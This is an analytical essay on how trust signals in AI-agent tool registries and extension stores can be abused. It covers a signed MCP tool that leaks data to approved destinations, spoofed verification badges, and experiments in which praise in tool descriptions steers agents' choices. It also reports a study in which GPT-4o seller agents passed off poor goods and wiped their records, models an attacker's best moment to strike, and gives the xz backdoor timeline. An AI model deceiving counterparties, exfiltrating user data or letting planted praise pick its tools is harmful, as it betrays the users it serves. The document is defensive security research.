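Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested what happens when a correctly signed MCP tool is malicious. Their tool correctly reads text from scanned documents, but a hidden routine keeps documents from earlier calls. Suppose an agent gives the tool a salary sheet and later an invoice, which the tool must send to an outside text-recognition service. The user's policy lets that service see invoices but not salaries. The routine attaches the salary sheet to the invoice and sends both. The signature is valid, and the service is an approved destination.

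The tool leaked data in all three trials when only a signature and a pinned key protected it. Aun and colleagues then ran three trials in each of the seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and internet addresses a tool can reach. The four configurations that enforce these restrictions in the operating system's kernel blocked every attempt to send data directly to an unapproved address. The routine that added old documents to approved requests still leaked data in every trial under all seven configurations, as did a variant that sent files the tool had permission to read but did not need.

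In a broader test of 91 variants, a list of approved destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own server but none of the 20 that sent data to an approved destination. A patient attacker may not need a second server, because many tools connect an agent to their publisher's own service, which users have to approve for the tool to work.

Aun and colleagues' remedy works without judging the tool or its publisher. It starts the tool once, without any user data, and then makes disposable copies of that clean process for each call. When a call involves destinations with different permissions, the destinations are grouped by permission, and each group gets its own copy containing only the data that group is allowed to receive. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service never holds the salary sheet, so the hidden routine cannot send the sheet to that service. Aun and colleagues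 detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, compared with 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the alternatives they tested. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

This method reduces exposure to one kind of harm. Somebody must first label the user's data and decide which destinations may see each label. A destination can still misuse any data it is allowed to see, and the method does not cover harmful commands sent to an approved destination. It would probably not stop the malicious Postmark server, which copied mail by adding a hidden recipient to messages it had permission to send.

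### Badges on harmful software

In May and June 2025, researchers at OX Security made VS Code display the blue check mark beside an altered extension. The editor looked up the extension's identifier in Microsoft's marketplace to check whether it belonged to a verified publisher. The researchers copied the identifying values from a verified extension into their own and added a command that opened the computer's calculator. They packaged the result as a file for manual installation, and it appeared with the original's check mark, download count and ratings. Similar tricks worked in Visual Studio, IntelliJ IDEA and Cursor.

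The editor had looked up the name in the file without checking that the file came from the owner of that name, which a signature check can do. Microsoft replied that the behaviour was by design, that the editor now checked signatures by default, and that an attacker could not publish such a file in the marketplace. OX Security found that the method still worked on June 29. JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ, said that IntelliJ warns users about plugins installed by hand, while Cursor said that it did not verify extension signatures. This look-alike attack works only on victims who accept a file from outside the official store, and a patient attacker does not need it.

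Harmful extensions also hold genuine badges. Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension that promised privacy, had more than 6 million users, a 4.7-star rating from 58,000 reviews and a Featured badge when Koi Security investigated it. It was also collecting users' conversations with AI systems. CyberInsider traces the collection to version 5.5.0, released in July 2025. That version replaced the browser functions that web pages use to exchange data, which let the extension read both sides of conversations on ten platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

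According to Koi's Idan Dardikman, quoted in The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), the company sold the conversations to advertisers. One of the extension's features warned people about sharing personal data with AI companies, while another sent the whole conversation to Urban VPN's servers. Koi found the same code in three more extensions from the publisher, bringing the total to over 8 million installations across Chrome and Edge. All the extensions had a Featured badge except the Edge version of one.

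If Google awarded Urban VPN's badge before July 2025, no later review caught the update in the months before Koi did. If Google awarded it afterwards, the reviewer either missed the code or accepted it.

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes a second case, in which two extensions copied a legitimate sidebar for talking to AI models, made by a company called AITOPIA. One of the copies had more than 600,000 users and a Featured badge. The copies asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", as SecurityWeek reports, and then took complete ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of open tabs. Both have since disappeared from the store. Extensions in ShadyPanda, a campaign whose operators ran clean software for years before attacking, also carried official badges.

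PolicyLayer's *MCP Registry OIDC Token Replay* describes a flaw in how the official MCP registry's software checked publishers' names. A publisher who releases a server through GitHub's automation service proves its identity with a temporary token that specifies which service it is meant for. Different installations of the registry software all accepted the same value for that service, so the operator of a rogue registry could take a token that a publisher had submitted there and use it to publish on other registries under that publisher's name. Version 1.7.6 fixed the flaw.

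### Whether agents heed badges

A badge can directly influence an agent's choice only if it appears in the agent's prompt. The ClawHub search results that Silverfort's agent received had no separate mark for the publisher. The closest experiments on how agents respond to such marks concern shopping, tool descriptions and search results.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) and asked agents to choose one of eight similar products. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version they shuffled the products, varied prices and ratings, and randomly attached tags such as "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored". Random assignment helps separate a tag's effect from the product's quality, since recommended products on a real website may be better.

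Each tag has an estimated coefficient β, and adding the tag multiplies the odds that the agent picks the product by e^β. For "Overall Pick" with Claude Sonnet 4, β was 1.060, so the odds rise by a factor of about 2.9. For a product with a 10% chance of being picked, the tag raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.321, or a 24.3% chance.

| Model | Chance without a tag | With "Overall Pick" | With "Sponsored" | Price rise that cancels out "Overall Pick" |
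|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 24.3% | 8.9% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 19.9% | 8.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 42.6% | 7.9% | 138% |

The agents therefore treated the platform's endorsement as valuable and discounted advertising. The same pattern appeared when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, which resembles what an agent gets from a tool registry. Telling the agents to prioritise price reduced the endorsement's effect.

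An agent choosing a tool would probably also favour one marked "Featured", but the size of the effect is unknown. Choosing a stapler carries no security risk, and "Overall Pick" is a recommendation, whereas "verified" usually concerns identity. Newer models have also replaced the three in the study. When Allouah and colleagues tested an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its preference shifted from products in the bottom row to those in the top row, so even a minor release can change this kind of behaviour.

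*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) studied tool choice directly, but tested praise rather than badges. Each trial gave a small OpenAI model a request and two tool listings, and the model had to call one of the tools. Wang wrote the listings from the same blocks of text, added praise with no checkable claims to one, and ran every trial with the listings in both orders. The table gives the increase in how often the model picked the praised tool, in percentage points.

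| Praise added | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | 31 | 39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | 18 | 16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | 7 | 24 |
| Outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | 6 | 4 |
| All four | | 44 | 43 |

The claims of popularity and authority convey roughly what a download count or a badge would, but the publisher wrote them. The combined effect of all four kinds replicated in subject areas that Wang had set aside for a final test, but no single kind's effect did after a correction for multiple comparisons. For GPT-5.4-nano, the effect of authority was too small to be statistically reliable even in the main test.

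Praise could also lead a model to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. When one tool's numeric limit was too small, such as an email tool limited to 3 recipients when the task needed 120, GPT-5.4-nano picked that tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with all four kinds of praise. It never picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Praise seems to affect the models' choices when they have to compare numbers, but not when the mismatch is obvious.

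In an earlier exploratory experiment, a "Sponsored" label reduced the advantage of sales language by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, but hardly at all in DeepSeek-V3. A general warning that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main study, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials when the descriptions mixed the tools' limits with praise in ordinary prose, and in 88% when they listed the limits in separate fields without sales text.

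This suggests that a registry should send its badges to agents in a field that publishers cannot write to. It doesn't show whether agents would give that field more weight than a sentence imitating a badge. Wang's agents also chose between two tools that they could already call, while an agent installing a tool from a registry may have dozens of candidates and could check their source code.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested reliability labels on tool output. They replaced the correct answers in web search results with plausible false ones and counted how often agents repeated the false answer. On average, six models did so 75.4% of the time when the results had no label, 70.3% when the label was "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High".

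Agents in the labelled conditions were also told to consider the labels, which may have made them more careful in general. The 4.6-point gap between "Low" and "High" is therefore a better measure of the label's own effect, and it is small. Labels naming the source made even less difference, with averages of 72.4% for results marked as coming from Wikipedia and 71.1% for those marked as from X.

These agents had already called the tool, so the experiment has little bearing on whether they would install it. It is more relevant to a registry that flags a suspicious tool without removing it. Agents that already use the tool might keep believing most of what it returns.

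### What legal identity adds

Badges reduce some attacks. A check on domain names stops strangers from impersonating a company in the MCP registry, and a six-month wait deters disposable uploads. But the wait mostly delays attackers and adds little work. An attacker can register 50 domains at once, publish a harmless extension under each, and have 50 publishers ready for verification six months later.

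Verified legal identities are harder to multiply in this way. They also make whitewashing harder, because a registry that knows who is behind a banned account can close that person's other accounts and refuse new ones. Victims also know whom to sue. OX Security reports that the makers of the fake AI sidebars hid behind pages hosted on Lovable, a website builder, which prevented researchers from tracing them. Google had given one of their extensions a quality badge, but the badge did not help identify who made it.

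The threat of punishment works best on publishers with a business or career to lose. It is weaker against a criminal in a country that will not prosecute, a shell company with no assets, or someone who has bought another publisher's verified account. Punishment also comes too late for users who have already received the malicious update. Legal identity may therefore make an attack less likely, but it does not reduce the damage an attack can do.

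The identity check also burdens honest publishers, since many open-source volunteers work under pseudonyms and may not want to send identity documents to a registry. A registry could require the check only for publishers whose tools run on many machines. Most volunteers would then never be checked, while a patient attacker would be checked before their tool ran on enough machines to be worth using in an attack.

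## What a clean record proves and when betrayal pays

Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of a registry's new publishers are honest, 0.9% are attackers who strike within a year, and 0.1% are patient attackers who wait longer. Out of 100,000 new publishers, 1,000 are attackers, so a user who picks a publisher at random has a 1% chance of picking an attacker. A year later, 900 of the attackers have struck and lost their accounts. The other 99,100 publishers have clean records, but 100 of them are attackers, so a user who picks one of these publishers at random has about a 0.1% chance of picking an attacker.

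The first clean year removes nine-tenths of the risk, but the second removes none of it if all 100 attackers are still waiting. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

odds of an attacker after a clean year = odds before × (chance of a clean year from an attacker ÷ chance of a clean year from an honest publisher)

If accidents are ignored, honest publishers and attackers who are still waiting always have clean years, so a clean year doesn't change the odds that a publisher is an attacker. Those odds fall only when some patient attackers strike. If half of them strike in the second year, a publisher with two clean years has about a 0.05% chance of being an attacker, half the chance after one. The chance can also rise, because attackers can buy honest publishers' accounts.

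Meanwhile, the number of machines at risk grows. The table shows the chance that the publisher is an attacker multiplied by an invented installed base, assuming no patient attacker has struck yet.

| Age of the tool | Chance that the publisher is an attacker | Installed base | Expected machines lost if any attacker strikes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| One clean year | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
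| Three clean years | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |

A user choosing between these tools should still prefer an older one, because it is ten times less likely to come from an attacker. But the expected damage the registry faces from the tool's next update has grown a hundredfold in three years. A registry that relaxes its checks on publishers with long clean records is therefore relaxing them where an attack would do the most harm.

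### The best moment to strike

How long a patient attacker waits depends on how quickly trust grows and what it costs to maintain. Let V(T) be the gain from striking after T years, c the yearly cost of looking after the tool, and r the yearly discount rate. The discount rate reflects ordinary impatience and the risk of losing the account, or the users, before the strike. At the start, a plan to strike at time T is worth

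e^(−rT) V(T) − c(1 − e^(−rT))/r

The first term is the gain, reduced because it comes later. The second is the total upkeep until then, discounted in the same way. The derivative of the whole expression is e^(−rT)[V′(T) − rV(T) − c], where V′(T) is the speed at which the gain is growing. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best moment to strike:

V′(T) = rV(T) + c

Waiting another year adds about V′(T) to the attacker's gain, but costs c in upkeep and rV(T) from delaying a gain already available. The attacker waits while V′(T) is greater than c + rV(T) and strikes when growth slows enough to make them equal. A tool whose user base doubles every year is usually worth more to an attacker later, while a popular tool that has stopped growing is ready to exploit. Stalled growth is a weak warning sign by itself, since most honest tools stop growing too.

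For an example with numbers, let V(T) = K(1 − e^(−gT)), so that the gain rises quickly at first and levels off at K. The best time to strike is then

T = (1/g) × ln[(g + r)K/(rK + c)]

With K = $100,000, g and r both 0.5 and upkeep of $5,000 a year, the attacker strikes after 1.2 years and takes $45,000. After discounting and upkeep, the plan is worth about $20,300 at the start.

### When a minimum age deters

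A registry might refuse to verify or promote publishers below a certain age. This affects an attacker only if the required age is longer than the attacker would have waited anyway. In the example, the six months that Microsoft requires for VS Code's check mark would change nothing. The next table shows the effect of longer requirements if the tool can gain users during the wait.

| Minimum age | Gain from the strike | Value of the plan, $5,000 yearly upkeep | Value of the plan, $500 yearly upkeep |
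|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45,000 to $49,500 | $20,300 | $24,500 |
| 2 years | $63,200 | $16,900 | $22,600 |
| 3 years | $77,700 | $9,600 | $16,600 |
| 4 years | $86,500 | $3,100 | $10,800 |
| 5 years | $91,800 | −$1,600 | $6,600 |

With $5,000 upkeep, a two-year waiting rule reduces the plan's value by only about a sixth, and the plan stays profitable until the required wait reaches 4.6 years. A shorter rule that makes the attacker wait longer than planned also makes the eventual strike bigger. A three-year wait raises the attacker's gain from $45,000 to $77,700, and users' losses probably rise with it, so the registry may see fewer attacks but lose more in each.

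A registry could instead withhold a tool from users until its publisher's account is old enough. This stops the installed base from growing during the wait, but an idle account costs an attacker almost nothing to maintain.

The last column shows the effect of cheaper upkeep, which could come from using a language model to fix bugs and answer users' questions. The attacker's preferred wait grows by only two months, but the minimum age needed to deter the plan doubles to 9.2 years. Cheap upkeep also makes small tools worth attacking. If K is $10,000, no strike is profitable when upkeep is $5,000 a year. At $500 a year, the attacker can wait 1.2 years and make about $2,000 per tool, or $100,000 from fifty tools run in parallel.

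### When honest income is worth more

These calculations leave out the income a tool can earn honestly. If the tool earns y a year, the attacker keeps waiting while V′(T) + y exceeds rV(T) + c. In the first example, with $5,000 upkeep, the attacker would not strike, and would behave exactly like an honest publisher, as long as the tool earned more than $55,000 a year.

Economists have studied this choice since at least Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In its main model, a listener repeatedly relies on information from an informant, who is either a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The listener can tell which only from the informant's behaviour. After each round the listener learns whether the information was true, and some rounds matter more than others.

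An enemy who lies in the first round gains a little and is never believed again. So the enemy tends to build credibility by telling the truth at first, then lies when the immediate gain outweighs what further trust could bring. Sobel shows that people can sustain long relationships this way without binding contracts, and also shows when it is worthwhile to exploit a reputation.

The stakes also vary between jobs for an agent tool. A document converter may handle recipes for months before an agent gives it an unsigned merger agreement. Its record with recipes is poor evidence of how it will treat the agreement, because a patient attacker had no reason to misuse the recipes. Starting a new tool on unimportant work still catches impatient attackers and limits what they can take.

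### Starting again

The enemy in Sobel's model has only one identity. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. Players in a large population pair up at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see every name's full history. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers joins.

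If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheater who can get a new name for free escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could all stop cooperating after any act of cheating, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation across the whole market.

Friedman and Resnick find a more stable arrangement, in which newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates, and established players cheat the newcomer some of the time. A player who cheats and returns under a new name then loses enough as a newcomer to cancel the gain from cheating. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, or to about 0.95 when that share is a tenth. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make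 mistakes, no other equilibrium does much better. Free names therefore make some suspicion of newcomers unavoidable, and much of the loss falls on honest newcomers. In a tool registry, they might face low rankings or long waits for a badge.

Dues discourage attackers who want to come back, but they do much less against someone who plans to strike once and leave. Friedman and Resnick assume that players leave at random, without knowing when. A patient attacker chooses when to leave, and Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that players who can do this would be tempted to cheat just before leaving.

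Charging for each new name has a different problem, since people value money differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a player stays for ten rounds on average, and a dollar matters a hundred times more to a poor player than to a rich one. Cheating once gains 1, so a fee has to reach 100 to deter the rich. A poor player would not join, because they can expect to earn at most 10 from the whole game. A registry that set its fee high enough to deter a well-funded attacker would also drive out volunteers.

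Friedman and Resnick prefer to solve this with a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and issues one pseudonym for a given market, using a cryptographic signature that hides which pseudonym the person received. The person stays anonymous but cannot get a second identifier of this kind for that market. This would largely end whitewashing, but a patient attacker needs only one identifier for the first attack.

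An attacker may not need a new name if the old record expires. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived partners, each of whom sees only the last few periods. An opportunistic player can cheat, behave well until the incident is no longer visible, and cheat again. Partners who can still see the incident know the player is opportunistic, but they trust the player a little more each period because they expect good behaviour to continue until the record is clean. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a "reputation bubble". Informed partners profit from it, and later partners, who know less, bear the loss.

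A registry that showed only the past year's incidents would encourage a yearly cycle of this kind. Users might even be right to install a tool eleven months before the next attack if they removed it in time, but agents that accept updates by default would not remove it. Displaying incidents permanently breaks the cycle but also gives the publisher a stronger reason to open a new account.

### Reputation as something to steal

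*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) combines future income, theft and restarting in one model. The model describes a provider of paid services, such as an AI agent trading under a blockchain identity. Customers give more business to a provider with a higher rating, and more still when a long record supports the rating. A better reputation therefore increases both the fees a provider can earn honestly and the amount it can steal.

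Gatta and colleagues first compare the two rewards within a single period. Stealing pays more than honest work whenever

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

The values below for θ, f and κR come from their baseline, and the value for a comes from one of their experiments. The model has no currency, so the table sets the largest possible volume of business at $10,000.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
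|---|---|---|
| v | Business that customers entrust to the provider in one period | $10,000 |
| θ | Share of v that the provider can steal | 0.7 |
| f | Share of v that the provider earns as an honest fee | 0.06 |
| κS | Deposit as a share of v, which the provider forfeits by stealing | 0 or 0.5 |
| a | Cost per period of tying up each dollar of the deposit | 0.03 |
| κR | Fixed cost of starting again after a theft | $500 |

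Without a deposit, the thief takes $7,000 and pays $500 to start again, leaving $6,500. An honest provider earns $600, so theft pays $5,900 more. Even a provider entrusted with $800 would gain by stealing in that period.

With a 50% deposit, the thief loses another $5,000 and keeps $1,500. The honest provider pays $150 to tie up the deposit and keeps $450, so theft still pays $1,050 more. The deposit must reach about 61% before theft no longer pays more at any volume of business up to $10,000. This comparison leaves out the cost of doing honest work well; including it would make theft slightly more attractive.

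This comparison ignores everything that happens after the theft. In the full model, the provider weighs continued honest income against the stolen money plus what it could later earn under its damaged identity or a new one. Gatta and colleagues derive a simple formula for when reputation changes very slowly. Suppose that income in the next period is worth 90% as much as income today, and that a provider who starts again attracts only $100 of business. The discounted value of all future fees from honest work with $10,000 of business is then $6,000. Theft is worth $6,554, which is $7,000 minus the $500 restart cost plus $54 in later fees.

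A less reputable provider with $3,000 of business would make $1,800 from honest work and $1,654 from theft, so it would stay honest. Theft pays more once business exceeds about $4,460. In this case, reputation keeps the smaller provider honest but not the larger one, whose customers have more to lose.

The result depends heavily on the provider's patience. If the next period's income is worth 95% as much as today's, honest work with $10,000 of business is worth $12,000 and theft never pays. Without a deposit, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when θ, the share of business the provider can steal, is greater than f/(1 − β), the value today of all future fees on each dollar of business. Here β is the value today of a dollar in the next period. When β is 0.9, those fees are worth 0.6, less than the 0.7 that the provider can steal. When β is 0.95, they are worth 1.2.

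Future income also reduces the deposit the registry needs. With β at 0.9, the formula gives a deposit of about 8% instead of 61%. But the smaller deposit is enough only if the provider cares about later fees and cannot quickly rebuild a reputation.

Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model numerically for combinations of rating and record length. Larger deposits generally reduced the range of reputations at which theft was the best choice, as did making a dishonest provider start from nothing rather than keep part of its old reputation. The simple formula was accurate when reputations changed only slightly each period, and became less reliable as they changed faster. If a registry doesn't connect an incident to the publisher, or shows it only on a deleted tool's page, the publisher keeps more of its reputation.

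Deposits also have drawbacks for honest providers. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the required deposit never increases the effort that providers who always stay honest put into quality, and may reduce it. They also warn that if tying up the deposit costs more than the fee earns, honest work loses money and theft could become more attractive.

### What a deposit would have to cover

The value at risk from an agent tool is hard to measure because the tool can often access much more than its task requires. A free calendar tool may earn nothing yet have access to passwords on 10,000 machines. Suppose an attacker can make $50 per machine, or $500,000 in total. If the registry has a 50% chance of detecting the attack and taking the publisher's deposit, the deposit must exceed $1 million to make the attack unprofitable on average. At a 5% annual return, leaving $1 million untouched would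 cost an honest publisher $50,000 a year.

Compensating victims could take a far larger deposit than removing the attacker's profit, since a stolen password that sells for $10 may cost its owner thousands. The registry therefore has to decide which of these the deposit should do, and then estimate either what users could lose or what an attacker could earn.

Either way, the deposit would have to grow with the installed base, or the publisher could put down a small sum early and attack once that sum was too small to be a deterrent. The deposit would also have to stay locked longer than it usually takes to discover an attack. Otherwise, the publisher could release a malicious update and withdraw the money before anyone noticed.

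Friedman and Resnick mention forfeitable deposits as an alternative to entry fees, but point out that they need a central authority to judge misconduct. With tools, that authority would have to distinguish a deliberate backdoor from a careless bug. It would also have to decide whether an honest publisher forfeits its deposit when an intruder takes over its account. Forfeiture would punish the publisher for the intruder's attack, and the deposit does nothing to deter the intruder, who loses none of it.

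Few volunteers could pay a deposit of this size. A registry could let a company or insurer provide it for them, or require one only for tools with broad access. It could also restrict what a tool can access. If the calendar tool can't read passwords, it needs a smaller deposit because there is less to steal.

### A market of language-model sellers

The models above assume that sellers work out what pays. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave in such a market. In each of five runs, ten sellers traded with ten buyers for ten rounds. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played every buyer and seller.

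Sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller who passed off a poor product as a good one made a profit of $6, compared with $4 for honestly selling a good one, and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. From a certain round on, sellers could wipe their records and start again.

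In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller about five known weaknesses of reputation systems. They did this in a separate interview that the sellers did not remember, so the questions could not directly influence later decisions.

| Weakness | What the seller could do | Sellers choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheat in the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drop a bad record and start again | 63.4% |
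| Initial window | Sell poor goods before buyers know anything | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat before bad ratings appear | 16.2% |

The exit question comes closest to a patient attacker's strike, and every seller chose the exploit every time. The interview answers are weak evidence of planning, however. The sellers' instructions made profit their sole objective, and each question described the exploit and offered it as option A, with the honest alternative as option B. The exit question asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close. The re-entry question stated that they had many bad reviews from past fraud, whether or not they did. The price question is also ambiguous, because many honest businesses start with low prices.

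Their actions are more informative. During these runs, about 26% of the products listed were poor ones advertised as good, and sellers wiped their records 10.6 times per run on average. Even that was restrained under the market's rules, because buyers had so much money that they bought every product regardless of ratings, and a seller lost no sales by cheating. Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every product in every round. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of whether the fear of losing customers keeps such sellers honest.

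Lei and colleagues also tested a form of deposit. Sellers could attach a warrant to a product, which put $8 at risk for each claim of good quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a false claim and collect the $8. A seller who cheated lost $2 overall if the buyer challenged. Cheating earned less than honesty on average if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
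|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of deceptive sales fell from about 13% to 3%. The improvement was less consistent when Lei and colleagues posted a message about competitors cutting prices. Deceptive sales then averaged 8.0 per run with warrants and 9.8 without, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

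Conditions in this market favored warrants, because every buyer learned the true quality immediately and could prove it. Someone whose calendar tool copies their passwords may never find out. If fewer than a quarter of the victims noticed in time to claim, a deposit on the same terms would not make honesty more profitable than cheating.

### Publishers the models fit badly

Most publishers of free tools earn nothing from them and post no deposit, so the model by Gatta and colleagues implies that nearly any of them with a sizeable installed base should steal. Very few do, presumably because they have consciences, careers and a fear of prosecution, which the formula leaves out. Sobel's division into friends and enemies describes these publishers better. Profit calculations are useful mainly for estimating what an enemy would do, and are little help in estimating how many enemies there are.

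A thief who plans to retire after one large theft ignores the future fees that a good name would bring, so only the single-period comparison matters, and the required deposit in the earlier example goes back up from 8% to 61%. An intelligence service may not care about money at all. A government that wants access to one ministry's computers could treat the loss of a $1 million deposit as a small, planned expense.

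Such an attacker may also ignore how many people have installed the tool. The timing rule still applies, but V(T) stays near zero until the target installs the tool, then jumps. The attacker could strike when the tool has only forty users, if one of them is the target. A registry that saves its strictest checks for popular tools would not apply them to this one.

Most of the models also fit quiet attacks poorly, because they treat betrayal as a single event that soon becomes public. Urban VPN's extension collected users' conversations for months before Koi Security exposed it. An attacker who can steal a little each day unnoticed doesn't have to choose between future income and theft, and has no reason to stop at any particular time.

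Finally, some harms can't be usefully measured in money. The model by Gatta and colleagues measures what a provider can steal as a share of the business entrusted to it. This works for payments but poorly for a leaked medical history or a deleted archive, which may be worth nothing to the attacker and a great deal to the victim. A saboteur gains no money from the damage, so a deposit based on the expected profit from theft would be close to zero.

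## Clean histories built by waiting

Investigators have documented waits ranging from three tool calls to years. Reports often describe both extremes as attackers building trust, so it helps to compare the cases on the same facts: how long the software stayed clean, what reputation signals the publisher had at the time of the attack, how the harm reached users, how long it took someone to notice, and how many machines were at risk. "Clean" means only that nobody has found malicious code from that period; the publisher may already have been planning an attack.

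### xz Utils

xz Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small, harmless patch, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). More patches followed, and Collin began accepting them in early 2022.

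That April, an unknown "Jigar Kumar" started complaining on the list that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been accepted, although Collin had already accepted four others. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer", Kumar wrote in June. Collin replied the next day that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. About two weeks later, a "Dennis Ens" mentioned those problems and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Many of the email addresses in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so they were probably Sybil identities. The attacker used them to pressure one tired volunteer, whereas the fake accounts on ClawHub and GitHub were meant to impress strangers.

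By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could add changes to xz without Collin's approval. In March 2023 they built their first release and had Google's automated bug-finding service send its reports to them. In January 2024 they moved the project's website to a page they controlled. By the time they attacked, Jia Tan had two years of useful contributions, the title of maintainer, and control of the project's GitHub organization, which is most of what a cautious user might look for.

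The attacker hid the backdoor's code in files for testing the decompressor. The project already had many test files that were not readable as text, so a few more looked normal. A script in the release archive, the source code from which Linux distributions build their packages, extracted the hidden code during the build and put it into liblzma, xz's library. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, doesn't need liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma.

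Once loaded, the code replaced the function that checks a visitor's RSA signature. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine before logging in (Przymus and Durieux, 2025, *Wolves in the Repository*).

The script was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so a build made directly from the repository would have left the backdoor out. A provenance attestation might have exposed the difference, but Jia Tan made the releases by hand. Collin (Larhzu on GitHub) confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both backdoored archives. The signatures were genuine because the attacker was by then one of the people authorized to sign releases.

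Jia Tan published the first backdoored release on 24 February 2024. Debian added it to its unstable branch two days later and to its testing branch on 5 March, and Fedora shipped it in its development version and the beta of Fedora 40. On 28 March, 33 days after the release, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund identified the backdoor. Debian went back to an older version the same day. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, says he investigated because SSH logins used a lot of processor time and valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported errors. Przymus and Durieux know of no machine attacked through the backdoor.

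Jia Tan's reputation did nothing to limit the damage. The damage stayed small because distributions try new versions on development and testing systems before adding them to the stable edition, and because Freund investigated a slow login.

The timing roughly fits the rule that an attacker waits while the prize is growing. Przymus and Durieux argue that Jia Tan aimed for the coming releases of Red Hat and Debian, which would have carried the backdoor to many more servers. There was also a reason to hurry, because on 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, which would have closed the route into OpenSSH. The idea had already appeared in other messages in late January, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the prospect of this change brought the attack forward.

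### When xz stopped being clean

Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January 2024, while *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the arrival of the hidden code to 23 February. By either date, Jia Tan had already contributed for about 27 months. Collin later had to recheck almost three years of commits, eight of which turned out to be malicious, all from 2024.

It is less clear when Jia Tan decided to attack. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in the first contributions and infers that they were meant to build trust. The invented supporters are better evidence of a plan, but they first appeared in April 2022, six months after the first patch. In principle, an ordinary contributor could have changed their mind, or sold or lost the account, during those six months. Early planning still seems more likely, because Jia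 Tan is presumably a pseudonym and nobody has come forward as the account's honest earlier owner.

In June 2023, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" contributed code that lets the library choose the fastest version of a function when it starts. This could have been a real improvement, but it also gave the backdoor a way to replace other functions. The name did not appear again until March 2024, when someone using it asked Debian to adopt the second backdoored release.

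### Looking for the next Jia Tan

If long-term infiltration leaves a recognisable pattern, a registry could search for it. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) tried this on the GitHub histories of xz and 19 similar projects. Among the 1,996 people who had proposed changes, Nealon looked for those who, soon after joining a project, had approved their own changes without anyone else's review.

Forty people had approved their own changes at least once. Nealon kept the 19 who first did so within two years of their first contribution, then dropped those who had started more than four years ago and those whose dates made no sense, leaving four people.

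| Contributor | Time to first unreviewed change | Unreviewed changes | Nealon's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 months | 43 | Became main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person |
| B | 7 months | 7 | Had contributed earlier under a different email address |
| Jia Tan | 10 months | 24 | The xz attacker |
| C | 20 months | 3 | Had an email address at the maintainer's own company |

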